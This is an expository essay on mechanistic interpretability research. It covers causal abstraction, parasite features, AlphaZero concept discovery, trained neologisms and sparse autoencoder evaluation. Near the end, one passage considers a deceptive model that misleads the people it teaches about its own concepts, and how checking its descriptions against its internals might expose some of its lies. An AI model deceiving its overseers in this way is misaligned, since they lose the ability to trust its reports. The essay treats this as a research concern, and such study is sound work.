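5. The network gives the right answers.

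Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption is almost certain to hold for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail for some language models in theory, though it seems to hold in practice.

The proof relies on being able to choose how the map handles combinations that no real input produces. Suppose an adding network never computes x + y as a separate step. Its activations still identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can rewrite those for 1, 2, 3 as "inner sum 3, input number 417". The swap changes this to "inner sum 9, input number 417". No real input has this description, so the map can translate it back into any activations, including some that make the network output 12. The network passes because the map was chosen to produce the right output. The same method would let the network pass as using any other route to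 the right total.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem decades ago, arguing that, on a loose enough definition, an ordinary physical object runs any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard give a milder example using the two pairs of objects. In it, a circuit checks whether the first pair matches and, separately, computes the final answer from all four objects in one step, without ever comparing the second pair. But the second pair matches exactly when the circuit's two results agree, so one can relabel the circuit's variables to include "the second pair matches", and the relabelled circuit passes every test. Most people would still say that it does not compare the second pair.

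### Experiments on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be found in practice, which a proof that they exist does not show. They first trained a small network on the two-pairs task, with each object given as four numbers. Rotations worked well in the early layers and much worse in the third, a pattern that earlier researchers had taken as evidence about where the network keeps its variables. The pattern disappeared when Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network of ten layers, because accuracy was then close to perfect in every layer. Their most powerful maps reached an IIA of over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights.

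Sutter and colleagues got more striking results with language models. They used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". Their high-level model had one inner variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person introduced. They tested Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones learned the task. With a powerful map, the high-level model matched Pythia models of every size. It matched all the untrained ones perfectly, although these do not satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption.

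Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Restricting maps to rotations or other linear functions means assuming how networks store information, and some small networks are known to store it in other ways. But if any map is allowed, finding one that works is meaningless. Researchers have replied in three main ways.

### Restricting the map

The first reply is to keep the maps linear and defend the assumption. Geiger, Harding and Icard say they know of no case where a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. A quantity that a linear map can extract should also be easy for later layers to use. Some researchers restrict the maps further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, uses linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector.

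*Parasite Features* is the most serious challenge to this reply so far, because it shows that linear maps can also find variables that a network does not use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues start with the absurd rule that a sentence about a man takes a singular verb and a sentence about a woman takes a plural one. No competent language model follows this rule. But a model may well have one direction in its activations that separates men from women and another that makes the next verb singular or plural, and a linear map can join the two.

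Let g be −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and let n be −1 for a singular verb and +1 for a plural one. For "the man next to the counter", both are −1. We can also describe the activations by g and n − g, which is a valid linear change of coordinates. Copying g from a sentence about a woman while holding n − g at 0 changes n to +1, and the model continues with "are". The apparent effect of gender on the verb comes only from the choice of coordinates.

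In this example, a pure rotation could at best bring n to 0, halfway to a plural. That fits what Sutter, Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1b, where rotations had some effect on the verb but a rotation followed by a small linear adjustment, in just two dimensions, had a much stronger one. They also prove that such parasites exist for linear maps in general whenever both directions are present and the inputs are well enough separated. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions, so rotations are less vulnerable to parasites but can still produce them.

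Nobody would believe the rule about men and women, so that parasite is harmless. Their other example could have fooled people. To add 27 and 64, one carries a 1 from the units column, and it seems reasonable that a language model does the same. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a map for Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open model with 8 billion parameters, that appeared to locate the carry. Swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 changed the answer from 91 to 81, as the algorithm predicts. They then deleted the two dimensions that the map had identified. Accuracy on ordinary sums went from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model hardly needed the supposed carry. (Models sometimes compensate for deleted parts, so this is strong evidence rather than proof.)

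A partial remedy is to move activations to every point in the two-dimensional plane and record the output. This let Sutter, Yao and colleagues see which direction separated the inputs and which one changed the answer. The two directions were perpendicular for the carry and for the rule about gender, but they lined up for genuine agreement between "keys" and "are". This check takes little work, and studies that use DAS should probably include it.

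Swaps can also push a network into states that no input produces, where its behaviour may not reflect much about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) examines this problem. Such a state is harmless when the unusual part of the activations has no effect on the output, but misleading when that part activates a normally inactive pathway. Parasites are harder to spot than most such cases, because a swap may produce activations that the network normally reaches from other inputs.

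### Testing on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and even grant that every network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, since the maps do give someone control over the network. But they deny that every such match is explanatory. People want an explanation so they can predict what a system will do in cases they haven't seen, and a contrived map won't help with that.

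Sutter and colleagues' own results support this. Their powerful maps worked on new sentences that reused the names from training, but accuracy fell sharply when the training and test sentences had no names in common, apparently because the maps had learned facts about particular names. As a positive example, Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used those variables to predict how models would behave on variants of a task. For instance, if a model decides whether a price lies between two limits by comparing numbers, it should use the same variables when the price is in Turkish lira.

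It is hard to say how new the test inputs have to be. *Parasite Features* shows that fresh examples of the same kind are not enough, because both parasites did well on sentences and sums that the search had never used. Testing every possible input is not feasible either. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define interpretability by a similar comparison of two routes, without the interventions. They note that the number of cases to check grows exponentially with input size. A grid of 10 by 10 black-and-white pixels already allows about 10³⁰ images.

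*Bucketing the Good Apples* suggests the more modest aim of stating the range of inputs on which a translation holds. That seems right to me for most practical purposes, but it leaves open what happens outside that range, where an overseer has most reason to worry.

### Counting the map's complexity

The remaining reply is to allow complicated maps but penalise their complexity. One could add the number of bits needed to describe the map to the number needed to correct its mistakes, and prefer the explanation with the lowest total. A map that memorises hundreds of names would then score worse than a simple one that is nearly as accurate.

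Sutter and colleagues' experiments suggest that a map's complexity does carry useful information, because the accuracy of simpler maps more closely followed what the model had learned. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task with Juana and Kristi after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate throughout training and even before it started. Maps of one or two layers reached that level only as training went on, and linear maps came close only once training was complete.

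But nobody has a principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy. Researchers had the same argument about probes several years earlier, since a powerful probe can also learn a task by itself, and they never settled it. Their proposals included checking how much a probe can memorise, plotting accuracy against complexity, and counting bits as above. No 2026 study seems to test such a penalty on alignment maps. The parasites also suggest that a penalty would not be enough, because the map that found the false carry added only a two-by-two table of numbers to an ordinary rotation. A penalty small enough to allow rotations would probably allow that addition too.

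### Where the high-level model comes from

All of these tests start with a high-level model that someone has already written down. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where". The researcher first proposes a possible algorithm, then searches for where the network might carry it out. DAS automates the search but cannot propose the algorithm.

A failed test gives limited guidance about what to try next, because the algorithm may be wrong or the researcher may have picked the wrong layer or too simple a map. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for the two-pairs task that begins by copying the first object. It scored about 50% with every map they tried, but further experiments suggested that the network contained the information and that their maps were too small to use it.

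A successful test does not rule out other algorithms either, since Méloux and colleagues showed that several different ones can fit the same network. An algorithm built from familiar concepts and one built from concepts nobody has thought of might both pass. A surveyor studying the nameless mixture that predicts house prices would test for age and for slope, and might get respectable scores for both.

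Sparse autoencoders could supply candidate variables that no person had proposed, which is why Geiger and colleagues include them in their framework. A researcher can swap a feature's value between two inputs even if the feature has no name. But to count the result as a success or a failure, the researcher has to predict what the swap should do, and that requires some idea of what the feature means.

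## Concepts that humans would have to learn

Causal tests can show that a feature matters before anyone knows what it means. Existing words may not express some of these meanings. On the fourth view, people will have to learn the missing concepts and name them.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue for this view from the premise, which they don't try to prove, that people and machines divide up the world differently. They call the set of human concepts H and the set of a machine's concepts M. The two sets overlap, but M also contains concepts outside H. A likely example comes from the 2016 match between DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished expert players, and the program went on to win. If some general pattern on the board prompted the move, nobody has yet worked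 out what it was.

A new word is useful only at the right level of detail. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one particular table, because they would almost never use it. "Thing" applies to everything, so it conveys very little. Words that catch on fall somewhere in between. "Doomscroll" is fairly precise and "vibe" is vague, but both apply often enough to be worth learning and exclude enough to be informative. Hewitt and colleagues place a full account of a network's arithmetic at the too-detailed end and tests of its outputs at the other. This is the trade-off of the information bottleneck, except that usage sets the balance instead of the parameter β, because speakers drop words that don't help them. Aiming for the middle is sensible, but it doesn't tell a researcher which of a million features are worth naming.

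They also think new words would keep researchers from being misled by their own expectations. In 2017, OpenAI found a single neuron that tracked whether text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". A label such as "sentiment-M" would remind researchers that the machine's version probably differs from the human one in ways they have yet to discover. Words can also be combined, so someone who had a word for what a model counts as a good answer could ask for answers that are good in that sense but short. Shani found that information theory lacks this kind of structure.

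Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be able to describe any concept, but they argue that relying on long descriptions would be tedious, as life would be without the word "house". That is a good reason to coin words, but it supports a weaker claim than the one in their title. They also expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen rather than close as models improve, because a system that outperforms people must be doing something that people don't yet know how to do. But superhuman performance alone does not show that a machine has new concepts, since a chess program might win by applying familiar ideas to many more positions than a person could examine.

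### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, without studying human games. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between its representations and human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for AlphaZero's concepts that have no human counterpart.

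AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses those figures to explore how the game might continue. For a given position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference, and that it corresponds to a direction v in the activations of one layer. If the preferred line brings about more of the concept, then the activations along it, z⁺, should point further in that direction at every step t than those along an inferior line, z⁻. They therefore solved

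minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimizing it tends to leave most of them at zero. As written, v = 0 also meets the condition, so a working version needs some minimum gap between the two sides. They reversed the inequality where AlphaZero preferred a line for avoiding something, such as losing a piece. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between those might be arbitrary. They narrowed down the possible directions by comparing the preferred line with several inferior ones that branch off at different moves.

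*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports checks on concepts that people had already labelled. In one late layer, directions fitted to part of the data satisfied the inequalities on 99% of new cases for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes, and 76% for a set of concepts from the chess engine Stockfish. Pushing the activations along a theme's direction also improved AlphaZero's choice of moves in puzzles on that theme. This is an intervention test, but only of familiar concepts.

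Most of the directions that the method finds are of little interest, because they represent familiar ideas or apply to a single position. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down in three ways:

1. **Late learning.** They searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart on the standard chess rating scale, preferred different moves. Concepts found there presumably took a long time to learn.
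2. **Teachability.** For each concept, they collected "prototypes", positions in which the same direction separates the preferred line from an inferior one. They then took the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's first choice on fewer than 20% of the prototypes, and trained it to imitate the final version on some of them. A concept passed if this student improved on the others. Choosing students in this way eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
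3. **Novelty.** They recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and extracted the main directions of variation in each set. A concept passed if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it more accurately than the human ones did, however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed the last two filters. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes improved the students as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training would have. Students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, even when the test also used random positions. So the students seem to learn something about chess in general from the prototypes, as well as the particular concept.

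The novelty filter is the least convincing of the three. In the same late layer, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, but the measure depends on how AlphaZero's own network represents human games. A grandmaster might have a concept that the network does not represent when it processes grandmaster games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty in chess is partly subjective, because almost any new idea resembles some older, more general one.

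### Teaching four grandmasters

The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former world champions in some form of chess. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally solved a new set on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random and never labelled or described the concepts. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

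| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which would put the average gain about seven standard errors above zero, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the published counts. If the 13 concepts are the sample, the standard error must be at least 0.32, so the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero.

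A more serious weakness is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group. Random assignment should prevent any systematic difference in difficulty between the two sets of puzzles, but with four puzzles per concept, chance differences could be large. The grandmasters may also have learned only that the answer in this study was usually a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but reply that players at this level routinely look for unobvious moves anyway. The researchers would have done better to show some grandmasters AlphaZero's lines for unrelated positions, the comparison they made with the student networks. The study shows that elite players can come to agree with AlphaZero more often after studying its play, and makes it plausible that they learned particular concepts.

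One concept that a grandmaster seems to have learned combines improving one's own pieces with provoking weaknesses in the opponent's position. In one puzzle, the natural move puts White's bishop on a good central square. In AlphaZero's line, the bishop first goes further along the same diagonal, which tempts Black to attack it with a pawn, and then returns to the central square. The pawn's advance weakens the defences of Black's king, so several moves later White can give up the queen (conventionally worth nine points) for a knight and a bishop (worth six together) and still stand better. Without the pawn's advance, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster missed all four puzzles on this concept at first and later solved two of four new ones. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, so any novelty lies in combining it with a slow, strategic queen sacrifice.

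Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. Before any teaching, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of these positions, but not all of the ideas behind it. In a later puzzle, AlphaZero's line pushed a pawn up the edge of the board. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because a Black rook could then protect the extra material. In AlphaZero's analysis, the rook was badly placed there and the pawn could keep advancing. Schut and colleagues also noticed that players more broadly tended to overthink in the final stage, often mentioning AlphaZero's move in their notes and then choosing another. These answers were marked as failures, but they may show that a player had recognised the idea without trusting it.

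Some of the differences may reflect aims rather than concepts. AlphaZero trained against an opponent as strong as itself, with no reward for winning quickly. People tire, run short of time and play other people, so they often prefer a slightly inferior move that is safer or harder to answer. A player could therefore understand AlphaZero's plan and still have good reason not to follow it.

Nobody managed to put the concepts fully into words. Schut and colleagues describe one as roughly moving pieces dynamically across the whole board, but warn that such labels oversimplify. They also say it isn't obvious what the examples of a single concept have in common. They therefore taught the concepts through examples, which suits grandmasters because they already learn from puzzles. The method might work for other systems, but they tested it only on AlphaZero.

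### Training a new word

Researchers can add vocabulary to a language model more directly. A model stores each word or word fragment as a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add one new word to the vocabulary and train only its embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the new word.

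They used Gemma-3-4B-IT, an open model from Google with about 4 billion parameters. Each training prompt was an ordinary question followed by "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. It was paired with one response that had the desired property, such as flattering the user, and one typical response that lacked it. Training made the first response more probable, both absolutely and relative to the second. There were 2,100 such examples, based on 700 questions, for each of seven properties.

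Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma what the new words meant. They had it give synonyms and answer twelve open-ended questions, and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed its replies to the questions into a single instruction. Because Gemma could easily invent such answers, they tested them with what they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the synonym or instruction and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way. In the table, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% matches the training examples.

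| Property | New word | Condensed description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well for everything except long answers. For four out of five more elaborate properties, such as mentioning islands in every answer, the new word worked about as well as a full description of the property or slightly better. The success of the condensed descriptions is more surprising, because nothing in training rewarded Gemma for describing the words. Its description of the word that produced wrong answers mentioned "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

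In an informal early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for a new word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply from Gemini-2.5-Flash from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had never been given the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that has the right effect on models but makes no sense to people as a translation.

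The synonyms are weaker evidence than the descriptions. Each new embedding started as a copy of an existing word's embedding, and some of Gemma's synonyms seem to describe that word. The embedding for short answers started as "accurate", and Gemma's main synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The embedding for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which had much effect. The starting word "accurate" also closed 27% of the gap for short answers by itself. The effect of "lack" is hard to interpret without knowing how often an arbitrary word in the same sentence shortens the reply.

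Most of these properties are also ordinary human concepts that the researchers chose in advance. The closest to a machine concept was "likely", meaning that Gemini assigns the answer a higher probability than it assigns to a reference answer. No human word means this. A new word for it succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt containing five examples. Hewitt and colleagues also trained words for short answers and for answers with more numbers, and used all three words together. The combination scored 0.48 on an average that penalises failure on any one property, compared with 0.39 for examples. Examples did better on short answers alone (92% against 74%), so the new words helped mainly where the concept was hard to convey.

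### Whether a new word explains anything

A new word for a machine concept could name it without explaining it, as when a candidate doctor in a play by Molière says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Researchers might feel they had made progress while understanding the concept no better than before. And if a direction in the activations mixes two unrelated things, giving it a single name makes them look like one concept.

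Hewitt and colleagues accept that referring to a concept is different from understanding it, and that new words don't ensure that an explanation is faithful to the model. So they judge a word by what people can do with it. In one of their early experiments, a Gemma model was asked to guess a number from 1 to 9. It chose 5 or 7 so often that 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. A new word trained to stand for variety in responses raised that chance considerably. Anyone can check this improvement without knowing what the word means to the model.

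This only partly answers the charge of emptiness, because control doesn't require understanding. A user can type "lack" and get a short answer without knowing why. In another early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues tried to convey a machine concept to people. Gemma scored its own answers out of 5, and they trained a word to separate high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. Answers averaged 3.8 when the prompt asked for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when it asked for the opposite. The sample answers suggested that Gemma gave higher scores to effusive, richly worded prose and lower scores to refusals. That is useful to know, but someone could have learned it by sorting the answers by score and reading them.

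A more demanding test would be whether people who have learned the word can predict what the model will do in new cases. The grandmasters took a test of this kind without being given any words, and the neologism experiments had no human learners. So no one has yet shown that a new word helps a person grasp a machine concept, which is the central claim of this view.

### Models as teachers

Examples alone may not be enough to teach harder concepts, especially to people who aren't world champions. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models do the teaching. Over many turns of conversation, the model would track what a user already understands and use this to help the user understand the model. The proposal draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best from tasks slightly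 beyond what they can do alone.

In their imaginary chess example, a language model with AlphaZero's abilities finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. It introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles designed for that player, and answers the player's questions. The grandmasters did not have this kind of interaction, and Schut and colleagues suggest a similar improvement, in which players could try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies.

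A model that teaches humans its concepts can mislead them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour, so they recommend inspecting a model's internals directly for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two methods, with researchers altering a model's activations while it describes the effects. A deceptive model would then have to keep its descriptions consistent with what the researchers could see. This might expose some lies, but only if the researchers understand enough of the internals to spot a contradiction.

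Lessons are hard to evaluate even when the teacher is honest. Two pupils will ask different questions and receive different lessons, which makes controlled comparisons difficult. If the concept is beyond any human expert, nobody can directly check whether the lesson was right. Kim and colleagues suggest using other language models as stand-in pupils to some extent, and measuring whether people do better at a practical task after the lessons. In the AlphaZero study, Schut and colleagues also filtered concepts partly by whether they could be taught to a network, but they warn that networks and people may differ in which concepts they can learn.

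### How much may remain alien

An alien concept is one that a model uses but that nobody can, in practice, express in existing human terms. People may still be able to learn it. Hewitt and colleagues, for example, describe AlphaZero's chess concepts as alien but learnable. The worst case for interpretability would be a concept that strongly affects what the model does but that people can neither express nor learn.

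Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conjecture that this case does not arise to any serious extent. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that people can understand the algorithms that neural networks use to generalise to inputs outside the training data. The principle still allows for alien concepts that contribute little to generalisation, and a network's memorised answers or useless quirks could stay obscure.

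Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a demanding standard for understanding, since an explanation must match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. They have some reason to expect that such explanations exist, because a network that generalises must have found regularities in its data, and regularities make a shorter description possible. But they accept that a shorter description need not be easier to understand, as with the smallest models of Rosas and colleagues, so this doesn't establish the principle. They also argue that mechanistic interpretability would be intractable if the principle were false. That gives researchers a reason to assume the principle, but it isn't evidence for it.

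To produce strong evidence against the principle, researchers would first need to find something inside a network that the network relies on for new inputs, for instance by deleting it and seeing performance collapse. They would then need to show that capable people could not learn what it does, despite good teaching and plenty of time. This second step is harder, because defenders of the principle can always blame the teaching. Still, the principle would be much less plausible if people taught with different methods repeatedly failed to learn concepts that other networks learn easily.

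The AlphaZero study can't settle the matter either way. Scores did not improve on 5 of the 13 concepts, but four examples are very few for learning a difficult idea. The successes are weak evidence about alien concepts in general, because Schut and colleagues selected concepts that a weaker network could learn from examples. Grandmasters would never have seen a concept that can't be taught this way. A fairer estimate would come from randomly sampling the features that AlphaZero's strength depends on and counting how many of them people could eventually learn to use.

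## How much of a network can be left out in practice

People can learn only so many new concepts, so it matters how much of a network's behaviour a manageable number of them would cover. Wentworth's hypothesis suggests that a few good summaries might cover much of it. The information bottleneck does not imply this, but it does imply that one can measure the shortfall. Researchers have measured it in four main ways: the share of the variation in activations that a description reproduces, the rise in the network's loss (its average prediction error) when the description replaces part of the network, how often the outputs still match the original network's, and how well the description performs on the inputs where it does worst. These measures can give very different results for the same description.

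### Variance explained

A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations x and returns a reconstruction x̂. The usual score is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and always guessing the average scores 1. The score takes little compute, but it weights each direction in the activations by how much it varies, which may have little to do with how much that direction matters.

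Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how misleading this can be. In the middle layers of the ten language models they examined, a few activations are so large that a single direction holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. If w is that direction's share, then

FVU = w × (FVU along it) + (1 − w) × (FVU everywhere else)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the share of variance outside the dominant direction, 1 − w, is about 0.0011. The autoencoder reproduced the dominant direction almost perfectly but left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. That added only 0.0011 × 0.33, or about 0.0004, to the total unexplained share, so the standard score was 99.96% of variance explained. Across the models tested, autoencoders with 64 active features left between 12% and 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

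The dominant direction also distorts judgements about which features matter. An autoencoder can rebuild it from many different combinations of features, and each training run learns a different one. In the five worst-affected models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 features whose removal did most damage had no match in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. To fix this, Delisle and Tan train the autoencoder with that direction removed and add it back afterwards, which makes the important features far more repeatable across runs. The change cut the remaining error by a third in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models, so most of the gap is not a side effect of the dominant direction.

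### Splicing a reconstruction into the network

A splicing test measures only the errors that affect the output. The researcher runs the network up to one layer, replaces that layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, runs the remaining layers, and records how much the loss rises.

The best-known result comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), which trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4, a model now several generations old. The layer was about five-sixths of the way through the network. By the measure that most earlier papers had used, the autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the model's performance. That measure assigns 100% to the model's original loss and 0% to its loss when the whole layer is set to zero. Zeroing a layer damages a language model so badly that even a poor reconstruction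 gets a high score. For example, if the original loss were 2 and the zeroed loss 12, a loss of 2.18 with the reconstruction substituted would score 98.2%.

Gao and colleagues preferred to measure how much computation it would take to train a model from scratch to the same loss as the spliced GPT-4. It was 10% of what GPT-4 had needed. Loss falls slowly as training computation grows, so a rise in loss that looks trivial can be equivalent to losing most of the training computation. The computation measure seems more informative to me, because people mostly want to understand large models for the abilities that small ones lack. But it is still an average, and it doesn't show which abilities the splice damaged.

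This result concerned one layer. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models need larger autoencoders to reach the same accuracy, which is discouraging for the much bigger models in use today. No comparable figure seems to exist for these models, since later papers mostly report other measures.

Explained variance and loss can rank two descriptions in opposite orders. *ReSAE* (2026) used two sets of autoencoders to replace activations at several layers of Pythia-1.4B. One set learned to reconstruct the raw activations, and the other learned to reconstruct only what a linear prediction missed. The second set explained less of the variance but kept the network's loss closer to the original.

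### What the leftover error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that autoencoders' errors are far from random. This matters because an interpreter could reasonably ignore the errors if they were random noise. The researchers tested several hundred autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models, and fitted a linear map from the original activations to the error. On new text, the map accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. A similar map predicted the size of the error even better, accounting for 70% to 95% of its variance in most layers. Larger autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones.

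Unlike the rest of the error, the part that no linear map could predict stayed about the same size in the middle layers as the autoencoders grew, provided that the number of active features was fixed. When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on that part alone, it reconstructed poorly and its features were harder to interpret. Yet this part of the error raised the model's loss about as much as its size would suggest, so the network uses it.

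Such a residue may arise partly because a sparse description uses only a few features at a time. Suppose activations vary equally in 4,096 independent directions, each following a bell curve. Keeping the 64 largest coordinates for each input preserves only about 12% of the variance. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves a general version, in which a cue along one direction survives but the recovered share of evenly spread variation shrinks towards zero as the number of directions grows. A sparse dictionary would then be good at finding simple triggers, such as a particular word, but poor at finding anything diffuse.

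Nobody has shown that the residue consists of this. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that autoencoders specialised for clinical text left less error in Gemma-2-9b than general ones did, but that more of that error was non-linear. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, treats it as an open question why some error persists as autoencoders grow, and adds that imperfect training also contributes error.

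### Replacing many layers at once

To follow a computation from input to output, a researcher needs a description of every layer. Besides attention, a transformer has blocks of neurons called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position in the text. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer language model with a transcoder. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it uses a few active features to predict an MLP's output from its input. In the study's cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs. The study left attention unchanged and called the result a replacement model.

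Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for this network had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active for each token (a word or piece of a word). The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text because it used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. Small errors at each layer also compound. If each of the 17 layers with an MLP independently had a 4% chance of changing the answer, only about half the answers would still match. The average reconstruction error was 11.5% on this network and 21.7% on the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the transcoder had 30 million features.

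Results from 2026 vary widely, mainly because the tests differ. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement model for a network with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time, though it was tested only on a few sets of 50 prompts about one kind of task. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. In ten sample comparisons, the new images kept the overall composition, object placement and style of the originals but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found little loss from replacing the last few layers of an image classifier, but clear damage from replacing every layer at every position.

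A simpler replacement than transcoders can match the original model's output probabilities more closely. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a single linear map to correct the output. In Gemma 3 4B and several other models, this gave a lower KL divergence from the original's outputs than transcoders did. It was much worse at reconstructing activations, but extra terms that improved the reconstruction did not bring the outputs closer to the original's. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems not to matter to the network's behaviour.

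Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are nearly copies of single neurons. In the later layers of the transcoders they examined, these features made up about half or more of all feature activity, and only they reliably reappeared when training was repeated. The raw neurons' strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but the neurons are harder to read overall because their weaker activations often mix several unrelated meanings.

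### From a replacement model to a diagram

Ameisen and colleagues wanted to explain individual answers, and a model that gives the same answer as the original only half the time is a weak basis for that. So for each prompt, they froze the attention patterns and added the missing part of every MLP's output back in as an error term. The corrected model matches the original exactly on that prompt, but this is no evidence that the features are right, because the model would match with any features once the errors were added back.

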